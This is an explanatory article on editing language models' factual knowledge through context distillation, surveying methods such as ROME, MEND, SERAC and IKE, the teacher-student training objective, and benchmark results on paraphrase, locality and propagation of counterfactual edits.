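# Model editing through context distillation

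## What model editing and context distillation are

Model editing means changing a trained language model's answers on one topic while leaving its other answers unchanged. Engineers edit models to correct errors and outdated information without training them again from scratch, which is expensive for large models. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain text were in its prompt, even when it isn't. To edit a model this way, engineers put a new fact in the prompt, record the model's answers, and train the same model to give those answers without the fact in the prompt.

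### Prompt and weights

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. To generate a whole answer, a program repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A "fact" in such a system shows up as a much higher probability for some next tokens than for others. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT reliably continues with "Seattle".

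One can change the model's output by changing either the prompt, which is the text to the right of the bar in the formula, or the weights $\theta$. A new prompt takes effect at once and needs no training, but it works only while it is in the context. A change to the weights persists, but the same weights also produce the model's answers about football and French grammar, so a change that fixes one answer can easily spoil others.

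### What an edit has to do

An edit is a change to a trained model meant to alter its answers on one matter and what follows from it, and nothing else. One example, also used in the essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Because the statement is false, it is useful for testing: a model that answers "Rome" after the edit is very unlikely to have done so before. Getting a model to finish that exact sentence with "Rome" is easy, but it is hard to change its answers to related questions to match while leaving its other answers alone.

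First, the edit has to work when the question is rephrased. The model must also answer "Rome" to "Which city should I fly to if I want to climb the Eiffel Tower?". In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) define an "equivalence neighborhood" as the set of questions with the same meaning as the edited one, paired with their answers. For example, "Who is the UK PM?" is in the neighborhood of "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". They say an editor generalizes if the edited model answers all the questions in that set correctly.

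Propagation, a more demanding requirement, is the spread of an edit to statements that follow from it but were not supplied. If the tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, the river nearby is the Tiber, and a visitor from Lyon has to cross a border. *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with sentences such as "Dracula makes me ___". Given only that *Dracula* is a drama horror television series, the model should prefer "scared" to the other options.

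Locality is the degree to which answers unrelated to the edit stay as they were; some papers call it specificity. Mitchell and colleagues measure it with the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence between two probability distributions is zero only when they are equal. To test whether an edit is local, researchers take questions unrelated to the edit, measure the divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after it, and average the results. A small average means the edit is local, because the model's answers to those questions barely changed.

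How well a test detects unintended changes depends largely on which unrelated questions the tester picks. Meng and colleagues found that randomly drawn facts make an insensitive test, because damage is most likely on neighbouring subjects. If an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome has taught a model to answer "Rome" for Parisian landmarks in general, the model will still name Messi's team correctly but will misplace the Louvre. Nor can a tester sort questions into "related" and "unrelated" by topic. "Where is the Louvre?" should keep its answer, while the answer to "How far is the Louvre from the Eiffel Tower?" should change to several hundred miles. The edit also leaves some answers undetermined, such as whether Rome hosted the 1889 World's Fair or the tower was moved there afterwards.

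Three benchmarks recur in work on these demands:

- CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 records, tests whether a false and initially improbable statement wins out over the true one, also in paraphrase, while nearby subjects keep the old answer.
- MQuAKE, from Zhong and colleagues in 2023, consists of questions that take several steps, so that the right answer changes only if the model carries the edited fact through the chain.
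- RippleEdits, from Cohen and colleagues in the same year, checks a wider range of logical implications that an edited fact should have.

CounterFact thus mainly tests paraphrase and locality. The closest it comes to testing propagation is measuring word overlap between the edited model's text about the subject and reference texts about things that really have the new property. An edit can therefore score high on CounterFact while hardly propagating.

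### The rival methods

The obvious way to edit a model is to fine-tune it, or train it further, on the new statement. Mitchell and colleagues observe that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model fails on rephrasings and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, attribute the method's bad reputation mostly to lost locality. They get competitive scores by applying the loss only to the tokens of the new answer and by training also on paraphrases and on facts that should not change.

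Locate-and-edit methods first look for the place where the network stores a fact. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name inside the model, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the right answer. This pointed to feed-forward modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editor ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one weight matrix there as a lookup table, in which a key $k_*$ stands for the subject and a value $v_*$ for what the model has stored about it. ROME changes the matrix so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" returns a value that yields "Rome", while minimizing the squared error on the other stored pairs. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and handles thousands of facts at once. A ROME edit changes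 a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, which suggests that edits may propagate poorly. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* reports a finding by Hase and colleagues that an edit's success does not seem to depend on whether it hits the place where the fact is stored, which casts some doubt on the "locate" step.

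Learned editors use a second network to compute how the model's weights should change. MEND, from Mitchell and colleagues, takes the gradient from fine-tuning on the new answer and passes it through small auxiliary networks, which turn it into a more targeted weight change. The auxiliary networks must first be trained on sample edits. One loss term rewards the right answer to a rephrased question, and another penalizes any change in the model's output on an unrelated one.

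SERAC, the system in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), leaves the original model's weights unchanged and stores edits in an external memory. A classifier checks whether each question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a separate "counterfactual model" answers using the question and the edit; otherwise, the original model answers. Both the classifier and the counterfactual model learn from examples of questions within an edit's scope, and the classifier also learns from examples outside it.

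In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to use it, without changing any weights. The usual example is IKE, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023. Gangadhar and Stratos object that IKE needs a model with strong in-context learning and handles only one edit at a time. Unlike the other families of methods, though, in-context editing doesn't require anyone to specify what follows from the edit, because the model infers that from the prompt. Context distillation tries to keep this advantage while removing the need for the prompt.

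### Conditioning on a text and training on it

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique under its present name. They had a long prompt that made a model act as a helpful assistant, and they wanted the same behaviour without the prompt, which took up room in the model's limited context window and required extra computation at every use. They gave two reasons for not simply fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt. A single prompt is a tiny dataset, on which a model overfits, and fine-tuning on a text has a different effect from putting it in the prompt, even when both work perfectly.

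Their example is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in its prompt, a model gives very high probability to 64 as the next number, then 65, and so on. A model fine-tuned on the list and given an empty prompt behaves differently. It has learned that texts of this kind exist, so it becomes very confident at counting once a count is under way, but in their experiment no amount of fine-tuning taught it that the first numbers should be 64 and 65. In their notation, $C$ is the context and $X$ is the text to be predicted. Fine-tuning pulls the model's general distribution $P(X)$ towards the distribution of the prompt, $P(C)$, while prompting gives $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution of what comes after the prompt.

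Fine-tuning a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" makes it more likely to write that sentence, while conditioning it on the sentence makes it more likely to write what would come next if the sentence were true. The second effect is the one that matters for an edit.

So Askell and colleagues trained towards the conditional distribution directly, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

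The first distribution comes from the teacher, which is the initial model $p_0$ with the context $C$ in its prompt and its weights frozen. The second comes from the student, the model being trained, which never has $C$ in its prompt. In an edit, $C$ is the premise, the text that states what the edited model should treat as true. In the number example, a student with zero loss would start at 64 with nothing in its prompt.

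Strictly, the KL divergence in this formula is an average over texts that the teacher would write. Askell and colleagues instead drew $X$ from existing text, half of it generic pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions, and compared the two distributions token by token. For each position they stored probabilities for only the teacher's 50 most probable tokens, so the loss compared 51 categories, the last of which combined the rest of the vocabulary. The formula also uses the same initial model for teacher and student, but they recorded the teacher's probabilities once, with their largest model of 52 billion parameters, and trained students of every size on them, so only the largest student started from the same model as its teacher.

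### The general form

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, generalized the technique. They contrast it with classical distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher with different weights and learns from that difference. In context distillation, the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the student learns from a difference in their inputs and sometimes in the outputs they must produce. The developer creates that difference by choosing four components.

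| Component | What it is | For the Eiffel Tower edit |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | The source of the raw questions $x$ | Questions about the tower, its surroundings and unrelated matters |
| Teacher template $T_{\text{teacher}}$ | A rule that turns $x$ into the teacher's prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", followed by $x$ |
| Student template $T_{\text{student}}$ | A rule that turns $x$ into the student's prompt | $x$ alone |
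| Answer extractor $f$ | A rule that picks out the part of the teacher's output that the student must reproduce | The whole answer, or only the conclusion after some reasoning |

The procedure draws a question $x$, lets the teacher write a completion $y$, and trains the student to produce $f(y)$. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid T_{\text{teacher}}(x))}\big[\log P_{\text{student}}\big(f(y) \mid T_{\text{student}}(x)\big)\big]$$

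This is a close relative of the earlier loss. A KL divergence splits into two terms:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log q]$$

With $p$ as the teacher, the first term is fixed because the teacher's weights do not change. So if $f$ returns the answer unchanged, raising the student's expected log-probability is the same as lowering the divergence. Snell and colleagues therefore class the method of Askell and colleagues as a special case in which the student template and the answer extractor both leave their input unchanged. In practice, Snell and colleagues too minimized the divergence token by token, because training on single sampled answers discards most of the information in the teacher's probabilities and makes the gradients noisy.

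Snell and colleagues needed the answer extractor for arithmetic. The teacher wrote out an addition step by step and the extractor kept only the final sum, so the student had to learn to add without the steps. For an edit, the extractor would let the teacher reason at length about what follows from the premise while the student learns only the conclusion.

Summing the losses for different teacher prompts distils several contexts into one model at once, even when the prompts together would not fit in the context window. Distilling contexts one after another, with each run starting from the previous run's weights, allows a later context to overwrite an earlier one.

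Snell and colleagues write that different researchers had already found variants of the basic idea independently. Besides Askell and colleagues, they name Wang and colleagues (2021) and Choi and colleagues (2022), who called their version "prompt injection", a term that now usually means an attack.

### The first edits of facts

Context distillation has been used to edit facts since at least 2022, when Snell and colleagues tried it in an appendix of the same paper. They took one fact for each of the 34 relations in CounterFact and wrote a teacher prompt that stated the new fact and told the model to leave unrelated facts alone. The prompt also included worked examples that explained why the edit did or did not apply. The model was TK-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The student inherited the teacher's success on paraphrases and its weakness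 on neighbouring facts.

A year later, Padmanabhan and colleagues devoted a whole paper to fact editing and wrote that they were "not aware of prior work that uses distillation for knowledge editing". The appendix had already done this, though it is easy to miss in a paper about instructions, training examples and arithmetic. The appendix also used a different task, CounterFact, which requires the model to give up something it has learned. Padmanabhan and colleagues mostly supplied definitions of things that had appeared after the model's training, such as ChatGPT for a model whose training text ended before November 2022, so the model had no old fact to give up.

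They named Askell and colleagues as their closest predecessor but changed the training text. Text from a general corpus hardly ever mentions the subject of a given edit, so they had a language model write continuations of the definition and trained the student on those. The questions or passages on which the student learns to match the teacher are called the transfer set. They tried distillation because models updated by the existing methods could repeat a new fact but drew few inferences from it, while models with the fact in the prompt drew them readily.

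## Why a counterfactual answer can become an edit

When asked which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if it stood in Rome, a chat model will answer Italy, even though the question doesn't state that Rome is in Italy. Context distillation trains answers like this into the model.

### The target

Let $p_0$ be the original model, $c$ the premise, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer. The edited model $p$ should satisfy

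$$p(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x, c) \quad \text{for every } x$$

If the original model answers correctly whenever the premise is in its prompt, and the edited model gives the same answers without the premise, then the edited model answers as if the premise were true. This reasoning is hard to fault, so the risk is that the original model answers incorrectly even with the premise, or that the edited model doesn't reproduce its answers.

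The editor has to write very little. For "Which river runs near the Eiffel Tower?", the right-hand side favours the Tiber, so the edit propagates. For "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", the premise makes almost no difference, so the target is roughly the old answer, as locality requires. The question of how far the Louvre is from the tower can't be handled by sorting questions by topic, but it needs no special treatment here either. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that the loss is zero on any token where teacher and student already agree, so the weights change only in response to tokens that the premise makes more or less likely.

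*In-Context Editing* uses the same target, the model's whole distribution given the added context, whereas fine-tuning uses a target that puts all the probability on one answer. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that a model that has learned a text should predict the same thing given only a short question as it does given the full text.

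Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, reach this target from reinforcement learning. They consider a trainer who wants to raise some reward $r$ while keeping the new model close to the current one, $\pi_k$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away. The best next model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_k(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(y,x)/\beta\big)$$

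If the prompted model $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ approximates $\pi^*$, one can solve for the reward. Up to constants that don't affect the result, it is

$$r(y, x, c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

In an edit, an answer therefore gets more reward the more the premise raises its probability. "Italy" gets a large reward, while "Shakespeare" gets none because the premise doesn't make it more probable.

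The approximation holds only if the prompted model does the task well and stays near the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions on a task that required a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool call. The model solved 42% of the examples alone and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt. The prompted model's KL divergence from the original was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, which is encouraging about closeness. The 100% is less impressive, because each demonstration was an expert's response to the same question the model was asked, whereas an edit such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" doesn't contain the answer to a question about the nearest river.

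### Where the argument can fail

Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the answers of an ideal reasoner who accepts the premise. Total variation distance, written TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Unlike the KL divergence it obeys the triangle inequality, so for every question

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, p^*) \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}\big(p,\; p_0(\cdot \mid x, c)\big) + \mathrm{TV}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, c),\; p^*\big)$$

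Training makes the student more like the teacher without bringing the teacher any closer to the ideal reasoner, so the student inherits the teacher's mistakes. *iSDFT* (2026) makes this criticism of standard self-distillation, which treats the prompted model as the complete solution when it may only point in a useful direction.

A premise can supply a correct conclusion and still leave the teacher reasoning in the old way. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this with a task that required calculations in base 9. When the teacher's prompt included a full reference solution, the share of the student's calculations done in base 9 reached 89% in one configuration. When the prompt included only the final result, the teacher did not calculate in base 9, and the student's share stayed below 4% in every configuration.

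Snell and colleagues say the teacher's performance is generally an upper bound on the student's. In their test on task instructions, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers, while distillation raised the student's score from 9.0 to 34.7. But students sometimes exceed the bound. In experiments by Padmanabhan and colleagues, one student scored 65.9% on inferences from new definitions, while the same model with the definition in its prompt scored 60.0%. They suggest that GPT-3.5, which wrote the training text, added extra information. This can't fully explain the result, because a student trained on text from its own base model also scored slightly higher than the prompted model, at 61.8%. With a second base model, however, the student trained this way scored below the prompted model.

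The gap between student and teacher can also stay large on questions outside the training set, because the equation applies to every $x$ while training covers a finite sample. Snell and colleagues showed how much the choice of sample matters. They assigned an index number to each of four classification tasks and trained a student to do the right task given only the number. Then they shuffled the numbers and trained again. In one version, each number appeared only with inputs from its own task, so the student could ignore the number and recognise the task from the kind of text. In the other, each number appeared with inputs from all four tasks.

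| Training inputs | Accuracy with the right number | Accuracy with the wrong number (should be low) |
|---|---|---|
| Own task only | 68 | 61 |
| Mixed | 70 | 16 |

An editor who tested only the right numbers would have thought the two students equally good. A student trained only on questions about the Eiffel Tower can reach a low loss by learning that landmarks are in Rome. This doesn't match the target, but only training questions about other landmarks would penalize it.

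### Asserted and supposed premises

The remaining difficulty is that $p_0(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that a text containing $c$ and $x$ continues with $y$, which can differ from the probability that $y$ is true if $c$ is true. The model may continue the text as if the premise $c$ were a mistake, a joke or the opening of a story, and the wording of the premise affects which.

Philosophers of language have a standard pair of sentences, which goes back to Ernest Adams, for showing how much wording can matter:

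- If Oswald did not kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the indicative sentence, the one with "did not", because Kennedy was shot, and if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. The subjunctive sentence, with "had not", is doubtful unless one believes in a conspiracy with a second gunman waiting. We judge the indicative by supposing we've found out that we were wrong about Oswald, while keeping everything else we know, including that Kennedy died. For the subjunctive, we consider how events would have gone if Oswald had acted differently, and in that case Kennedy would probably have left Dallas alive.

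Distilling a statement would give a different edit from distilling a supposition. If the teacher accepts the statement "Oswald did not kill Kennedy", the student should still say that Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. If the teacher works from "Suppose Oswald had not killed Kennedy", the student might say that he ran for re-election in 1964. A premise meant to correct an error or report news should therefore assert the new fact. Tests would be needed to show how reliably models respond to such differences in wording.

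Asking the teacher to suppose a premise also affects how it phrases its answers. Asked to suppose that the tower is in Rome, a teacher is likely to write "In this scenario, the nearest river would be the Tiber." The loss trains the student to reproduce the teacher's words, including the hedges. The student would learn to write "in this scenario" to a user who has mentioned no scenario, and it would learn the Tiber as part of a hypothetical rather than as a fact. This is an inference from how the loss works, and no experiment cited here tests it for supposed premises. However, Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar problem, in which students opened answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text in view. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed these openings. *GATES* (2026) instead filters out questions that mention the source document and teacher answers that refer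 to it. Neither method would catch a teacher that writes "would be" throughout, so it is simpler to state the premise as fact from the start.

A bare assertion may still be a poor premise. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with an assertion that explains why the fact changed. For each edit, they had a language model write a short news article that stated the new fact, declared the old one obsolete and invented a plausible reason for the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the Eiffel Tower. They distilled one student from a teacher that read the article and another from a teacher that read only the new fact. Then they measured the self-refutation rate, how often an edited model states the new fact and then denies it in the same answer.

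| Model | Premise | Self-refutation rate | Accuracy on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Bare fact | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fact with a cause | 5.8% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Bare fact | 22.7% | 14.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Fact with a cause | 6.5% | 67.0% |

A single self-refuting answer marks the whole edit as a failure, and some prompts offer the old and new answers side by side to provoke a return to the old one. Even under this strict count, the difference between the premises is large on both models. Li and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may need the explanation less, or may be less likely to accept it.

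The student also learns the invented cause. When asked why, the edited Qwen model gave the intended explanation for 83% to 87% of its successful counterfactual edits. After an edit that moved the origin of cricket from England to Australia, it cited the discovery of colonial-era documents from the 1790s, which the article writer had made up. Li and colleagues count such answers as evidence that the model has learned the logic of the change. These answers are also new falsehoods that the edit didn't require. For a true update, the researchers note, a real news report can replace the invented one.

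### What should follow from an edit

The equations so far use the ideal answers $p^*$, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often no one can write these answers down. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should absorb new information, and list twelve open problems, several of which concern the target.

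Many possible worlds fit the same edit. A model told that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American, both Canadian, or both something else. Similarly, an edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where he lives instead. Hase and colleagues mention David Lewis's proposal to pick the world most similar to ours, but observe that often no single world is clearly the most similar. They also present the Obama example in two ways, once as something learned from a reliable source and once as a counterfactual, "If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots". Treating the edit as an assertion removes that ambiguity but still doesn't determine which country the two men share.

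Distillation can proceed even when the premise leaves a question open, because the teacher always produces some distribution. But the teacher answers each question separately. In one answer, engineers may have moved the tower to Rome, and in another, Eiffel may have built it there. A student that matches the teacher perfectly will then give different users different histories. Specifying one history in the premise, as the articles of Li and colleagues do, prevents this.

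A related complaint is that editing datasets typically supply a pair such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London" without the speaker, source or surrounding conversation that people use to decide what a claim means and whether to believe it. This objection applies more to the data format than to context distillation, whose premise can be as long as the prompt allows and can name its source. Hase and colleagues add that models should sometimes resist a false claim. A teacher that does this is a problem for editing, because the student also learns its objections to the premise.

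The conclusions a model should draw from a new fact also depend on its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many unseen objects one thinks there are. If the apple is the last unseen object in the world, it settles the question, but if billions remain, it is almost no evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact, and a tester can't call a model's surprising conclusion an error without knowing what else the model believes. In distillation, the teacher is the same model, so it at least reasons from the model's own background beliefs, but any errors in those beliefs also affect the consequences it draws.

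For some edits, nobody knows the consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues want editing methods to work even on beliefs this basic, because the hardest cases make the best stress test. But no standard exists for the right answers in these cases, and context distillation can't avoid that problem.

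Context distillation holds up better against their objection that editors have no reason to expect rational revision from a few steps of training on a sentence. Training to predict text, they argue, never taught the model to revise its beliefs when facts change. In context distillation, the prompted model works out what follows from the new fact, and training only copies the result. Whether prompted models revise their beliefs rationally is a separate question, but researchers can test it before they change any weights.

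### A test against exact probabilities

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right answers are known. They took people, places and properties from the Wikidata database and imposed dependencies between properties, so that where someone studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. From this they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about 100,000 true facts, in sentences of the form subject, relation, object. An 83-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the corpus memorized over 90% of the facts.

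The standard of comparison was a Bayesian model, which counts each sentence in the corpus as one observation and updates its probabilities by exact rules. To predict an occupation $o_d$ for a person $s$, it averages over the places $o_u$ where the person may have studied:

$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s)$$

Suppose that 70% of one university's graduates in the corpus are politicians. If an edit makes it 95% certain that a person studied there, the probability that she is a politician should rise to at least 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665. The Bayesian model treats an edit as new evidence, either 1,000 observations or just enough to reach 95% certainty.

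Hase and colleagues then edited the language model across 5,000 test cases by fine-tuning a small set of added weights on the new sentence. The most informative cases are those in which the edit should also change a second fact about the same person.

| Sentence tested | Agreement with the Bayesian answer before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
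| The same relation for another person | 91% | 90% |

The edited model learned the new university every time but almost never updated the person's occupation to match. Its average error in the probabilities of facts that depend on the edit rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The model often gave the edit a different probability even when it was only restated as "it is true that...".

This is strong evidence about fine-tuning on a bare statement, but it doesn't count against context distillation, which the experiment did not include. This model also could not have been a good teacher, because it never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better. With a model that can reason from a premise in its prompt, researchers could use the same design to measure separately how far the teacher is from a rational reasoner and how far the student is from the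 teacher.

### Reading the consequences before training

Outside such artificial worlds, distillation at least lets an editor read the chosen consequences before any weights change, as long as the teacher generates its answers in advance. An editor who finds the teacher's answer about the Apollo samples silly can rewrite the premise and generate the answers again. With ROME or MEND, the editor finds out what follows from an edit by questioning the edited model.

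The forum post *what if parameter updates were text* makes a similar case for distilling "advice strings", prompts chosen because they help a model do its tasks. Each weight update then comes with text that people can read, adjust or veto. The post is a proposal without experiments, and the text it discusses is the teacher's prompt. Reading the premise gives a fair idea of an edit's purpose, but the consequences have to be read separately.

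Reading the teacher's answers turns an undefined target into a choice that someone has made and can defend, though the choice may still be wrong. The reading covers only the questions in the transfer set, and Snell and colleagues' index numbers show how differently two students can behave outside it. Even within the set, a written answer is only one sample from the teacher's distribution, while the student learns from the probabilities of many alternative tokens, including continuations no one has read. An editor who corrects individual answers by hand without changing the premise also gives up part of the original argument, because the student then learns answers that the model did not derive from the premise and that may not fit the others. When the student trains on text it writes itself, the teacher only scores that text, so there are no finished teacher answers to approve beforehand.

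## How well models answer under a false premise

Every test of in-context editing also tests a model that could serve as the teacher, so anyone editing a model can use these tests to find the teacher's mistakes before training a student on them.

### Results of in-context editing

The best-known result in favour of the method comes from Cohen and colleagues (2023), who tested several editing methods on RippleEdits, their benchmark of an edit's logical consequences. The methods that changed the weights mostly failed to carry an edit over to related facts, and a simple baseline that only put the new fact in the prompt scored best. This is encouraging for distillation, but the other methods did poorly, so the ranking doesn't show that a teacher prompted this way is reliable.

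Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, looked at what else the prompt should contain. Their method, IKE, puts 32 worked examples before the new fact. Each example has a new fact of its own, a question and the right answer, and there are three types:

- A "copy" example asks for exactly the fact that has just changed and gives the new answer.
- An "update" example asks for it in other words and also gives the new answer.
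- A "retain" example asks about something the new fact doesn't affect and gives the old answer.

If the example's new fact were "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a retain example might pair the question "Where is the Louvre?" with the answer "Paris". A retrieval program picks the examples most similar to the edit and puts the closest match last, next to the real question.

Zheng and colleagues compared this prompt with one containing only the new fact on 2,000 CounterFact edits. The figures below are the percentage of tests in which the model gave the correct answer, old or new, a higher probability than the other. For neighbouring subjects such as the Louvre, the old answer is correct.

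| Model and method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| GPT-J, bare new fact in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J, new fact and 32 examples | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| GPT-J, edited with ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| OPT (175 billion parameters), bare new fact | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| OPT, new fact and 32 examples | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

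With only the new fact in its prompt, GPT-J preferred the new answer for about 62% of the neighbouring subjects. A teacher with this error rate, told that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, would often place the Louvre there too. OPT, nearly thirty times larger, did slightly worse, so size alone did not help these models confine the edit to its subject, though the worked examples did. Both are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and a chat model might need less guidance.

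The percentages also don't show how weak some of the preferences are. On paraphrased questions, GPT-J's probability for the new answer averaged 33 points above its probability for the old one when it was given only the bare fact, and adding the examples raised this margin to 65 points. Distillation copies probabilities, so a student would learn the narrow preference too. Zheng and colleagues report a 30-point gain over ROME in specificity, but that gain is in the average margin. By the simple count in the table, ROME is slightly ahead on GPT-J.

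In ordinary in-context editing, the model has to process all 32 examples again with every question, so *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) looks for a much shorter prompt with the same effect. The long prompt is less of a problem in context distillation, because only the teacher processes it, and only during training.

However, badly chosen examples can do harm. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two CounterFact edits on which IKE failed. In one, the model answered the original question correctly but not its paraphrase. In the other, it got both wrong, probably because the retain examples were partly about languages while the edit was about a location. Both cases were picked to show the advantages of a rival method, so they don't establish how often such failures happen. Still, when an edit fails, it may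 be worth checking the examples before concluding that the model is at fault.

Later models also get near-perfect scores on the edited question and mediocre ones on what follows from it. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran IKE with Llama-2-7B on zsRE, a set of factual questions. The model scored 99.6% on the edited questions and 99.2% on rephrasings, but only 64% on locality and 71% on portability, which tests whether the model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

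Models answer less accurately when a question reverses the false premise. For example, if the premise names a new capital for a country, the reversed question names the city and asks which country it is the capital of. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested this on several models, and a revised version added LLaMA-3 8B. With the new fact in the prompt, the models scored between 92% and 98% on direct questions but only between 38% and 54% on reversed ones. Other editing methods scored even lower on the reversed questions.

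The difficulty is still a research problem. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of prompt as a trade-off between changing the edited answer, changing every answer that logically depends on it, and leaving all other answers unchanged.

### Overriding one fact while using others

In *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) distinguish two abilities that a teacher needs at the same time. They illustrate both with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

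If a prompt says that Paris is in Italy and asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a model has to suppress its stored fact that Paris is in France (contextual override) but still use its stored fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (selective retrieval). A model that lacks the first ability answers "France". A model that lacks the second might disregard everything it has stored about Paris, and then it can't infer that the tower is in Italy.

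The Paris question is only an illustration. In their main test, Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o a premise about cause and effect, beginning with "Assume that", and asked whether one event would cause another. The answer had to be yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. They sorted the premises by how each related to the model's existing knowledge. They tested the model with step-by-step reasoning, both before and after fine-tuning it on 160 worked examples of such questions.

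| Relation to stored knowledge | Premise | Question | Reasoning step by step | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain damage infrastructure? | Above 95% | Near 100% |
| Adds to it | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | About 80% | About 85% |
| Contradicts it | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50% | About 75% |
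| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | About 75% | About 90% |

Most edits contradict something the model has stored. When the premise did this, GPT-4o did no better than chance, and its answers wavered between the premise and its stored knowledge. It also got about a quarter of the questions with irrelevant premises wrong, which for a teacher means poor locality. This matters because nearly every question people ask an edited model has nothing to do with the edit.

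Yamin and colleagues describe the gains from fine-tuning as marginal, but in their results it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from about 50% to about 75%, which halved the errors. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, fine-tuning lowered accuracy when the premise was irrelevant, so it can damage answers that an edit should leave unchanged.

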